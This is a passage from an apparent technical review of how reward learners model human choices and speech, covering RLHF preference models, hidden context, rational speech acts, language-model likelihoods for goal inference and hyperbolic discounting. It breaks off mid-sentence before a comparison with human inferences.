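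The regret model, however, assumes that people recognize the best action when they see it, which the researchers had deliberately made hard in the delivery game. The choice between the two models also matters less for most current training of language models. Annotators usually compare complete answers to a single prompt, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that the differences between the models largely disappear when there is only one step. They expect the differences to return as developers train language models on longer tasks.

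Newer work also assumes that people look beyond the rewards in the clip. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret that includes the long-run value of actions but makes fewer assumptions about the person. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to chatbot answers, on the grounds that people compare an answer with better ones they can imagine.

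In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that people imagine a perfect agent. A short route along a cliff is best for a flawless driver but bad for a clumsy one, so a person's judgement should depend on how capable the agent seems. They showed some participants a video of a self-driving car that drove well, and others one of a car that drifted across lanes and crashed. Both groups then compared the same clips of legal driving, choosing between a faster car and a more cautious one. Those who had watched the crash preferred the cautious car more often (p = 0.015, 46 people per group).

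The effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from a third group that had watched no video, and the analysis used only answers participants gave with very high confidence. Still, it suggests that the same clip can mean different things to people with different expectations of the agent. These differences need not prevent learning. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), one simulated person believed that a robot could move through walls and another did not. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, because its likelihood allowed for each person's own estimate of what would happen after the clip.

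Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change people's judgements to fit the likelihood. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them only slightly towards regret, perhaps because people were already close to it. Training people to calculate either quantity moved their answers towards it within the same game, but only the summed-reward training carried over to a new one. The groups had nine or ten people each. Even so, the first result means that a designer who changes the wording may also have to change the likelihood.

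### Context that the learner does not have

People may also base their judgements on something missing from the learner's data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context. It includes who the annotator is, what instructions they had, and anything they could observe but the learner could not.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose one point from reading about it and the other 20 percent gain ten. Mentioning the grant then gains users 1.2 points on average but loses four out of five comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons will score the answer without the grant higher, because a comparison records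 which answer the student preferred but not by how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there is hidden context, the standard fitting method ranks answers by Borda count. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden influences act as independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. In general the two rankings can differ, and they prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

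One remedy is to fit several reward functions. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that annotators belong to a few groups, each with its own reward function, and weights the groups according to the prompt. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgements about humanitarian aid, weights its reward functions by recorded facts about the situation, so that it doesn't average many cultures into a rule that none of them holds. If nobody recorded which annotator made each choice, comparisons of two answers may not be enough to separate the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that the learner then needs rankings of three or more answers.

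Sometimes the learner has information that the person lacked. If an annotator approves an agent's final report without having seen the error in its log, a reward model trained on the whole log may learn that the error was acceptable. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests giving the reward model only what the person saw. *RLHS* (2025) instead gives the person more information, by showing them simulated consequences of an answer before asking for a judgement.

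### Signs that the set or the grounding is wrong

The clearest sign that the robot has assumed the wrong set of options is that the person chooses something outside it. Freedman and colleagues advise the robot to fall back on some safe default behaviour when this happens.

Comparisons can also conflict in ways that no single reward function can fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each choice equal a difference between two rewards, so they must add up to zero around any closed loop of options. Suppose people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, B to C 88 percent of the time, and A to C only 60 percent of the time. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of zero. The fitted rewards rank B first, even though majorities prefer A to both B and C.

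*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) explains how limited attention can produce this pattern. B may have an obvious advantage over C, while A's advantage over both is hard to notice, for example because it depends on a fact the reader would have to check. A nearly even split between two answers can therefore mean that they are about equally good or that most people missed the difference between them. The usual likelihood treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

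Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2 percent of the log-odds could not be explained by any set of scores, compared with the 2.5 percent expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that a single score per model is not quite right, although using one reduced predictive accuracy only slightly. The cause is unclear, because pooling different voters and prompts can produce the same loops. The evidence was also weaker (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

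To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of scores to each answer instead of a single score. They calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves account for. They tested this on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. Another version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because an r² of 0.53 came from mixed objectives in one version and a single objective in the other, a designer should look for a drop in r² when combining datasets instead of using a fixed threshold.

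The ranges themselves are useful. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25 percent of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

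Response times may add information that the choices lack. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, whereas a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. The relevant difference was always visible in this task, so the experiment doesn't show that response times would reveal a difference people had overlooked.

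None of these signs would appear for the shopper with the peanuts. The flashy pack is in the robot's choice set, and if the shopper overlooks the cheaper one every week, the choices will be consistent. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person. Here, the robot would ask whether the shopper had seen the cheaper pack.

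## Modelling what people say, with speaker models and language models

If the robot asks whether the shopper saw the cheaper peanuts, the shopper might answer "no", "which ones?" or "I only buy that brand". To learn from the answer, the robot needs the probability that the shopper would give it under each goal. That probability is harder to specify than the probability of picking one pack from a shelf.

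The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over the choice set, which here is everything the shopper might have said. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10²⁴ strings of eight words, and although most are nonsense, there are still far too many sensible ones to list. People also choose their words for a listener. Someone who wants a flat white may ask a barista who knows them for "the usual" and give a new one the full order. The goal is the same both times, so a likelihood that depends only on the goal can't predict which words the person will use.

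### Speakers who reason about their listeners

Cognitive scientists model such choices with the rational speech acts (RSA) framework, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three steps. With g for what the speaker knows and the listener has to work out, the steps are

L0(g|u) ∝ 1 if u is true of g, and 0 if it is not

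S1(u|g) ∝ exp(β U(u, g))

L1(g|u) ∝ S1(u|g) P(g)

L0 is an imaginary literal listener, who knows only the dictionary meanings of words and rules out whatever the utterance contradicts. S1 is the speaker, who picks utterances by the Boltzmann rule. In the basic version, the reward U is the logarithm of the probability that L0 gives to the truth after hearing the utterance, so the speaker prefers informative utterances. L1 is a listener who applies Bayes' rule with S1 as the likelihood. S1 is therefore the speaker model that the designer needs for P(u|g).

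Sumers and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who tells Bob, "I ate some of the cookies." Strictly speaking, this is true even if she ate them all. Suppose Bob thinks it equally likely that she ate all of them or only some, and that she could have said either "some" or "all". The literal listener would give each possibility 0.5 after hearing "some", but would be certain after hearing "all". At β = 1, the speaker model gives these probabilities:

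| What Alice did | Says "some" | Says "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Ate some but not all | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ate all of them | 0.33 | 0.67 |

When Bob hears "some", he gives "some but not all" a probability of 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.33), or 75 percent. At β = 3 it would be 90 percent. He favors "some but not all" because Alice passed over a more precise sentence. If she had been filling in a form that offered only "none" and "some", the same answer would have left him at 50 percent, so his inference depends on the choice set, as it does in the lunch example.

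### A flight and the reason for wanting it

People often ask for one particular thing in words that also reveal why they want it. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also an expensive one. The choice of flight might suggest a taste for expensive travel, but the customer mentioned the airline and not the price. Their speaker model therefore mixes two ways of producing a sentence:

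P(u|g) = α P_action(u|g) + (1 − α) P_reward(u|g)

P_action describes a customer who identifies the best available flight and says something that would get a listener to book it, while P_reward describes a customer who states general preferences regardless of which flights are available. Lin and colleagues fixed α, which sets the balance between the two, at 0.5.

Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the customer prefers JetBlue or prefers expensive flights. Both goals lead to the same flight, so P_action gives "the JetBlue flight" the same probability under each, say 0.5. P_reward might give it 0.9 under the first goal and 0.1 under the second. Mixing the two models equally gives 0.7 and 0.3, so the learner becomes 70 percent confident that the customer prefers JetBlue, compared with 90 percent using P_reward alone. The learner is less confident with the mixture because it allows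 for the possibility that the customer may have named the airline only to point out the flight.

To test the model, the researchers built a game called FlightPref. They paired online workers as customer and assistant and gave each customer a hidden set of weights on eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. In each round both players saw three flights. The customer described the best one, and in later rounds the assistant could book a flight without waiting for a description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost 20, so customers had a reason to explain their preferences as well as point to a flight. The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games.

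The researchers then had each model infer the weights from the customer's words and choose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The action part alone was right 52.8 percent of the time, the reward part alone 57.8 percent and the mixture 59.1 percent. A learner that knew three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the other five, would score 60.2 percent.

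Most of the improvement over treating language as a pointer to an action came from the reward part. Adding the action part gained only 1.3 points, though this gain was statistically significant. The reward part helped early in a game, when customers tended to mention the features they cared about most. Later, customers repeated themselves, but the action part could still learn about the features they had not mentioned from each new choice of flight.

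The results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because the researchers tested it on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. The customers were also acting out preferences they had been assigned. The researchers computed the denominator by summing over a fixed list of short sentences from the training data, so what the model learned from one sentence depended on which others were on the list.

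The fixed value of α was another weakness, because some customers said just enough to identify a flight ("the cheaper the better") while others described their tastes at length. An oracle that picked whichever part worked better in each round would have raised accuracy to 62.9 percent.

### Advice for one choice or for many

Sumers and colleagues explain when people switch between these two ways of talking. In their example, a guide advising a tourist on picking mushrooms can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("blue mushrooms are bad"). The instruction is useful at the current patch but useless where that mushroom doesn't grow. The description may be less exact for the current patch but more useful at later ones.

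Their speaker cares about the tourist's rewards instead of the accuracy of the tourist's beliefs. For a tourist who will visit H patches, the value of an utterance is

U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

U_present is the reward the tourist can expect at the current patch after hearing the utterance, and U_future is the average reward over patches the tourist might visit later. Only U_present counts when there is one patch, but U_future gets three quarters of the weight when there are four. In simulations, instructions worked better for one patch and descriptions worked better for longer trips.

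The researchers asked people to play the guide and kept data from 99 of them after attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, giving 2,772 utterances. The guides saw whether a tourist would visit one, two or four patches. As the model predicted, they preferred instructions for one patch and descriptions for longer trips, and 96 of the 99 used both. Guides chose their advice from drop-down menus of nine instructions and sixteen descriptions. The study therefore supports the account of why people choose one kind of message, but it doesn't address the problem that speakers can normally choose from an unlimited number of sentences.

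The model also wrongly predicted when speakers would exaggerate. A speaker who cares only about the tourist's rewards should sometimes say that spots are worth two points when they are worth one, because this makes the tourist more likely to pick a spotted mushroom. People regularly gave the true value even when exaggerating would have worked better. A learner could infer more from each description if the likelihood included this preference for the truth.

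### When the learner assumes the wrong kind of speaker

A learner usually doesn't know how far ahead a speaker is thinking, or whether the speaker is trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they simply pursue the goal, and pedagogic if they choose actions that will teach the robot what the goal is. They ask whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or a pedagogic person for a literal one.

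Their example is a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is not allowed, both stay on the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes a literal person lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one third, while one that assumes a teacher lowers it to zero. If the person was in fact literal and grass is allowed, the second robot is wrongly certain that it is not. The opposite mistake is milder, because a robot that takes a teacher for a literal person still updates in the right direction, but by too little.

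Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff. The proof starts with a literal person and a robot built for teachers. Replacing the robot with one built for literal people can't lower the payoff, because that robot is by definition the best response to a literal person. Then replacing the literal person with a teacher can't lower it either, because a teacher by definition does at least as well with this robot as a literal person does. So a teacher with a robot built for literal people does at least as well as a literal person with a robot built for teachers.

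The proof assumes that the robot's model of each kind of person is exactly right. To see what happens when it is not, Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people who had moved through small grids of coloured tiles, some safe and some that carried a penalty. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group knew that a learner would watch, and earned a bonus for what the learner then did. Many in the second group looped over safe tiles to show the learner which ones were safe.

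As predicted, the robot guessed the costly colours less accurately when it mistook literal people for teachers than when it mistook teachers for literal people. The robot built for literal people did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person didn't help.

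The participants taught by moving through a grid, but the evidence from teaching with language is more favourable to assuming a helpful speaker. Sumers and colleagues compared five ways of interpreting the mushroom guides' advice, and scored each by the average reward a tourist using it would get at future patches.

| How the learner interpreted the advice | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| By dictionary meaning only | 0.79 |
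| As advice for one patch | 0.83 |
| As advice for four patches | 0.91 |
| Knowing the real number of patches | 0.93 |
| Inferring the number from the advice | 0.94 |

Assuming the wrong number made the results worse, but even the worse guess did better than the dictionary. The last method works because an instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present patch, while a description suggests a longer view. It did slightly better than using the real number, presumably because the guides did not follow the theory exactly. These guides knew they were giving advice and had nothing else to do. Someone talking to a robot while cooking may think less about what it will learn, and Milli and Dragan's warning matters most in that situation.

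### Scoring a sentence with a language model

All of these speaker models need a list of sentences that the person could have said instead. A language model does not. It gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in view of the text so far, and the probability of a whole sentence is the product

P(u|x) = P(u₁|x) × P(u₂|x, u₁) × P(u₃|x, u₁, u₂) × …

Here x is the text before the sentence. This text can describe a goal or a plan. The probabilities at each step add up to one over the vocabulary, so there is no need to sum over all possible sentences.

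Nguyen-Hien and colleagues worry that typos and length change the probabilities a language model assigns to a sentence. This problem is less serious here because the learner scores the same sentence under every goal. If a typo makes the sentence a thousand times less likely under every goal, that factor cancels out. The typo distorts the learner's belief only if it changes the likelihood more under some goals than others.

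*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2023) uses GPT-3 in this way to infer the shared goal of a person and a robot in a maze. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) develops the idea further in a system called cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS). The paper starts from requests such as "Can you hold that door?", which don't specify which door but are clear to anyone who can see where the speaker is going.

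CLIPS doesn't ask the language model what the person wants. It models the person as choosing a goal, making a plan for both partners by the Boltzmann rule, and picking a few important steps from that plan to mention. Those steps form a command in a simple formal language, such as "hand over key 1, which is blue". The language model then supplies the probability that someone would express this command as "Hand me the blue key", after seeing a few examples of commands and their wordings. Since several commands could lie behind one sentence, the likelihood adds them up:

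P(u|plan) = Σ P(u|command) P(command|plan)

Suppose someone asks for the red key in a maze that contains three red keys. The request fits all three, but only one is on an efficient route to the yellow gem that the person is walking towards. CLIPS uses both the request and the person's movements to infer which key they mean, and fetches it. In a household simulation, a person who has laid three plates asks for forks and knives, and CLIPS infers that three of each are needed.

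The researchers compared the probability that different methods gave to the person's real goal, in 30 maze problems and 25 household ones.

| Evidence used | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the maze, 100 participants averaged 0.67, and their average judgements correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so, as in the earlier maze studies, this agreement with observers doesn't show that the model predicts how people make requests.

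CLIPS does not let the assistant treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person. If the assistant counted its own standing still as part of the shared plan, it would conclude that the person had a goal that required no help. CLIPS also uses base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as chat assistants, because they gave more diffuse probabilities. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one wording would give any other wording a probability near zero, and the ratio between two such tiny probabilities could depend on accidents of phrasing.

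GPT-4V, a model that could read images as well as text, gave the real goal in the maze a probability of only 0.29 when the researchers asked it directly. Newer models are better at this. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting a model to work out what an ambiguous household request means, using four models up to GPT-5. It found no significant difference between the methods in any of sixteen comparisons, and success depended mainly on the model's capability and the difficulty of the request. Neither method computes a likelihood, and the study didn't include CLIPS, so it doesn't show how much an explicit likelihood would add.

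### Modelling an interpretation instead of the words

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *QuickLAP*, avoid the probability of the words altogether. Their robot learns from people who correct it by hand while speaking, for instance by turning the wheel of a simulated car and saying "Stay away from the cones!" They call it "not feasible" to specify how people produce free-form sentences from hidden preferences. Instead, a language model translates the sentence into a proposed change, μ, in the weights of the robot's reward function, along with a confidence score. Here the change would be a larger penalty for driving near cones. The likelihood applies to this change:

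P(μ|g) = a normal distribution with mean g − ĝ and variance σ²

Here g is the person's real weights and ĝ is the robot's current estimate of them. The person is assumed to see how the robot behaves, compare it with what they want, and say something that would correct the difference. High confidence makes σ² small, which gives the words more influence. The turn of the wheel has its own likelihood, a version of the Boltzmann model with a penalty for effort.

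Suppose the steering alone would raise the cone penalty by 0.5, the language model outputs an increase of 2, and the prior has a variance of 1. If σ² is 0.1, the robot raises the penalty by 1.86. If σ² is 10, because the person only said "Stay away!" and there was also a puddle nearby, the robot raises it by 0.64.

This makes the calculation easy, but the designer still has to specify how wrong the language model's guesses are likely to be when it infers the goal from the words. The normal distribution describes this error. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the guesses are right on average and that the confidence scores reflect real uncertainty, and they list calibration as an open problem. The language model also receives the steering correction as input when it interprets the sentence, so one turn of the wheel can influence the estimate twice.

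The researchers tested the same method on scripted and real speech. In the driving simulations, with scripted sentences such as "Steer clear of the cone", learning from language alone worked about as well as the full method. They then showed 15 non-expert users how the car should drive and had them correct it with a steering wheel and their voices. In this test, the full method's average error in the learned weights was 0.46, compared with 0.57 for language alone and 0.58 for steering alone. Both differences were significant.

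The users' instructions were often less direct than the scripted ones. For example, some said "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the robot's features. One user told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", which the language model resolved because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

Other recent systems replace the likelihood with a language model's judgement of how well a goal fits what the person did. In Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, a person and a robot build a structure from blocks, each seeing a different view of the target. For each goal the person might have, a language model generates plausible moves, and a second call to a language model compares these with the moves the person made. The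 robot therefore doesn't have to solve a separate planning problem for every goal, which the Boltzmann model would require. In a pilot with five graduate students, the human–robot team needed fewer steps with this inference than without it.

Ghose and colleagues similarly have a language model rate how relevant each answer is to each goal, and use the rating in place of the answer's probability. A relevance rating isn't a probability. "Warm" and "in a bowl" may be equally relevant to oatmeal, although people who want oatmeal are far more likely to say one than the other.

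### Role-playing a person with each goal

Ma and colleagues return to the probability of the words themselves. Their method, GOOD (Goals for Open-ended Dialogue), keeps a list of goals written as sentences, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". When the person says "I'd like something sweet", the learner prompts a language model once for each goal g with the instruction "Role-play as a person who wants g". It then adds up the scores the model gives to the tokens of the person's sentence, without having the model generate a reply. The sentence should score higher under the cocoa prompt than under the noodles prompt.

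The prompt also includes the conversation so far, which partly deals with the problem of a person who says "treat" three times out of habit. Once the word has appeared twice, a good language model will assign it a high probability whatever the goal, so the third "treat" is weaker evidence about the goal than the first.

Nobody can list every goal in advance, so the learner builds the list as it goes. It begins with one entry, "Unspecified", for which the language model role-plays a person without any stated goal. If someone says "I'd like something refreshing", that sentence may be more likely from a person with no stated goal than from one who wants cocoa or noodles. When "Unspecified" scores highest, the learner uses a language model to generate new goals that fit the conversation, and then scores the sentence again. In every round it also drops goals that a language model classifies as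 irrelevant or that have been the least likely for several rounds. It then passes the most likely goals to a planner, which chooses what to do.

### Dividing by a sum over goals

To turn the scores into a likelihood, Ma and colleagues use the formula

P(u|g) = π(u, g) / Σ π(u, ĝ)

where π(u, g) is the language model's score for the utterance under goal g, and the sum runs over all the goals on the list. Unlike a true likelihood, this adds up to one over goals instead of utterances. It is what the posterior would be if all the goals had the same prior.

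Whether this matters depends on what π is. If π is the probability of the sentence, the denominator is the same for every goal and cancels in Bayes' rule. The posterior is then correct even though the quantity labelled P(u|g) is not a true likelihood.

The cancellation fails if π comes from raw logits. A logit is the score a language model computes for a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The model converts them by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. That sum depends on the prompt, and therefore on the goal. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words and the person says "sweet".

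| Role-play prompt | Logit for "sweet" | Logit for "savoury" | Probability of "sweet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cocoa | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Wants noodles | 4 | 6 | 0.12 |

With even priors, the probabilities make the learner 88 percent confident that the person wants cocoa. If it uses the exponentials of the raw logits for "sweet" instead, it compares e³ with e⁴ and gives cocoa only 27 percent. This happens because the noodle prompt raised the logits of both words, which has nothing to do with what the person wants. Adding the same number to every logit in a context leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training a language model fixes only the differences between logits, and their overall level can vary from one prompt to another. The errors also add up over a sentence, so if one prompt raises every logit by 0.5, a sentence of eight tokens will favour that goal by a spurious factor of e⁴,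 or about 55.

Ma and colleagues write that they sum the logits for the words of the utterance, but elsewhere they call the result a log-likelihood, so they may have added either raw logits or log-probabilities. The safe choice is to convert each logit to a log-probability before adding.

Lin and colleagues tested a similar shortcut in FlightPref. Their network also produces raw scores, which the full model divides by a sum over utterances. Dividing by a sum over reward functions instead lowered accuracy on new flights from 59.1 percent to 53.6 percent.

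Even with true probabilities, dividing by a sum over goals removes information about how well any goal explains the utterance. If "something refreshing" has a probability of one in a billion under both cocoa and noodles, the formula gives each goal 0.5, just as it would if the sentence were common under both. The "Unspecified" goal lets the learner compare these probabilities with the sentence's probability without a stated goal. If that probability is one in ten million, "Unspecified" gets 0.98 and the learner looks for new goals.

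### How well GOOD works

Ma and colleagues first tested the scoring method by itself on five-option multiple-choice questions. They had a language model write four paraphrases of each answer and used the twenty paraphrases as the list of goals. They then scored the original correct answer under each paraphrase and counted a success if the highest-scoring paraphrase was one of the correct answer's own. The method succeeded 94.4 percent of the time with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 88.3 percent with the 70-billion-parameter version. Adding "Unspecified" to the list reduced these figures to 93.2 and 86.4 percent.

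This shows that the scores can match sentences that have the same meaning. Real requests are usually less direct, as when a person who wants cocoa says only that it's cold outside. The larger model also did worse, which is odd because larger models generally understand language better. The test can't show whether the cause is the scoring formula, the prompts or something else, but it gives a reason not to assume that a better language model makes a better likelihood.

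The full system then shopped for groceries for ten imagined customers, such as someone with a gluten allergy who was baking a chocolate cake, and did household tasks in a simulator for five more. The researchers compared it with two simpler versions. One kept a list of goals but used a language model to pick the most likely one, without computing likelihoods. The other chose its actions from the conversation without keeping a list of goals.

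Human raters judged the full system's results significantly better than those of the version without likelihoods in both settings, but found no significant difference from the version without goals. Language models acting as raters preferred the full system to the version without goals for groceries, but not for household tasks. With 13 human evaluations in one setting and 19 in the other, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Still, it provides little evidence that tracking goals with Bayes' rule produced better results than letting a language model read the conversation.

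Ghose and colleagues later compared GOOD with other methods in 967 simulated cooking sessions. When the robot had no list of recipes, GOOD's top guess was right 56.7 percent of the time and it made 13.4 mistakes per session. A small language model that only picked the next action scored 56.4 percent and made 13.1 mistakes. Ghose and colleagues' own method, which also uses the person's actions as evidence, made 4.9 mistakes without asking any questions. GOOD was at a disadvantage because it learns only from dialogue and had little more than a pair of preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", to work with.

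Both studies used simulated people. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play each customer from a written profile. Their likelihood assumes that a person with a goal talks like a language model told to role-play someone with that goal. The customers in these tests were themselves role-playing language models, so the tests couldn't show whether real customers talk differently.

### Whether language models talk like people

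A direct test would give people known goals, record what they say, and compare their words with the probabilities a role-playing language model assigns to them. The studies of CLIPS, QuickLAP and GOOD didn't do this. FlightPref would suit this test because it pairs thousands of real sentences with the preferences behind them, although those preferences were invented.

Indirect evidence gives some reasons for caution. QuickLAP's users were vaguer than its scripts and sometimes contradicted themselves. In the mushroom experiment, people preferred true statements to more effective exaggerations. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gave a range of language models questionnaires from psychology, economics and other fields, and found that groups of models were more cooperative and more uniform than human society. That study measured the models' own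 choices, not their predictions of people, so it doesn't show that a role-playing model would expect people to be too rational.

But if the same uniformity carried over to role-play, it would make a learner overconfident. In the snack example, the likelihood of "I'd like a treat" was 30 percent for someone who wanted sweet and 10 percent for someone who wanted savoury, which made the assistant 75 percent sure of "sweet". Suppose a language model plays both kinds of person more stereotypically, and uses the phrase 40 percent of the time for sweet and 2 percent for savoury. The assistant would then be 95 percent sure, and would be less likely to check before fetching a biscuit for someone who wanted crisps.

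## Modelling biased and short-sighted choosers

Whether the input is a sentence or an action, the Boltzmann model can take a repeated mistake, like the daily smoker's, for a preference. To avoid this, the designer has to model the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, errors and biases included. The choice rule can stay the same, but it now works on perceived values:

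P(u|g) ∝ exp(β V(u, g))

Here V(u, g) is how good option u seems to a person with goal g at the moment of choosing. A bias changes the likelihood by changing V.

### A small reward now or a larger one later

Most IRL methods assume that people discount exponentially, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites decades of behavioural research in which a hyperbolic curve fits people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away is worth its full value divided by 1 + kd, where a larger k means a more impatient person. At k = 1, the first step of delay halves the reward's value, but going from ten steps to eleven reduces it by only 8 percent.

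Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as time passes. In an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, they switch to the $100.

Suppose a person can take a reward worth 5 now or wait two steps for another reward, which is worth 8 to them under goal L and 3 under goal S. The two goals have equal prior probability, and k and β are both 1. The person takes the immediate reward.

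| Assumed chooser | Probability of taking the small reward under L | Probability under S | Posterior for L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

A patient person with goal L compares 5 with 8 and would rarely take the small reward, so the first learner almost rules L out when it sees that choice. A hyperbolic person with the same goal compares 5 with 8/3, or about 2.7, and usually takes the small reward, so the second learner learns very little from the choice. If the person takes the small reward ten times, the first learner's probability for L falls below one in a trillion, while the second learner's falls only to 0.32.

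Under the hyperbolic model, waiting is much stronger evidence than giving in. Someone with goal L waits 9 percent of the time and someone with goal S 2 percent, so seeing the person wait once raises the probability of L to 0.83. The learner could also ask the person to choose in advance, when both rewards are three steps further off. Someone with goal L then values the earlier reward at 5/4 and the later one at 8/6, and so slightly prefers to wait. Choosing the later reward would raise the probability of L to 0.62.

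When the designer does not know whether the person is patient, the learner can treat patience as another unknown and use Bayes' rule to infer it together with the person's preferences. If the learner starts with even odds on each kind of chooser, seeing the person take the small reward leaves it 67 percent confident that the person discounts hyperbolically, and lowers L to 0.34.

### People who foresee their own weakness

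The discount curve alone doesn't determine how people plan, because some people anticipate that they will change their minds. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and a benefit of 30 comes one step after the exercise. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 beforehand, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

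A person who discounts hyperbolically can be a resolute, naive or sophisticated planner. A resolute planner joins a gym and exercises, sticking to the original plan. A naive planner joins but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated planner foresees going home and never joins. All three have the same reward function and the same discount parameter k, so a designer who settles on hyperbolic discounting still has three likelihoods to choose from. With exponential discounting the three behave alike, because it is the only form of discounting under which preferences never reverse over time.

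Even if we pick the right one of the three, we may not be able to infer everything about the person's preferences from their choices. To this chooser, a benefit of 2 that arrives a step later and a benefit of 1 that arrives at once are both worth 1. If the person will get the benefit whatever they do next, we can't tell from their choices which of the two it is, but an assistant that plans patiently on their behalf would need to know. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps allows ambiguities of this kind.

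Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a Bayesian learner that can model a person as a naive or a sophisticated planner. Their example is a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shops. Both may prefer the café, but Alice is naive and did not expect to be tempted, while Beth is sophisticated and planned around the temptation.

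The value of an action a in situation s, seen from d steps earlier, is

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected EU of the next action, at delay d + 1

U(s, a) is the undiscounted reward. The two planners differ in how they predict their next action. A naive planner expects to choose it using today's discounted values, which measure delay from now. A sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero, because the next step will then be the present. The model also gives each restaurant one reward on arrival and another a step later, so doughnuts can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

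The learner then jointly infers the person's rewards, beliefs about which restaurants are open, type of planner, k and β. It concludes from Alice's path that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's path is that she wanted noodles, walked there without knowing it was shut, and settled for the café.

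The researchers compared these inferences with people's in three experiments:

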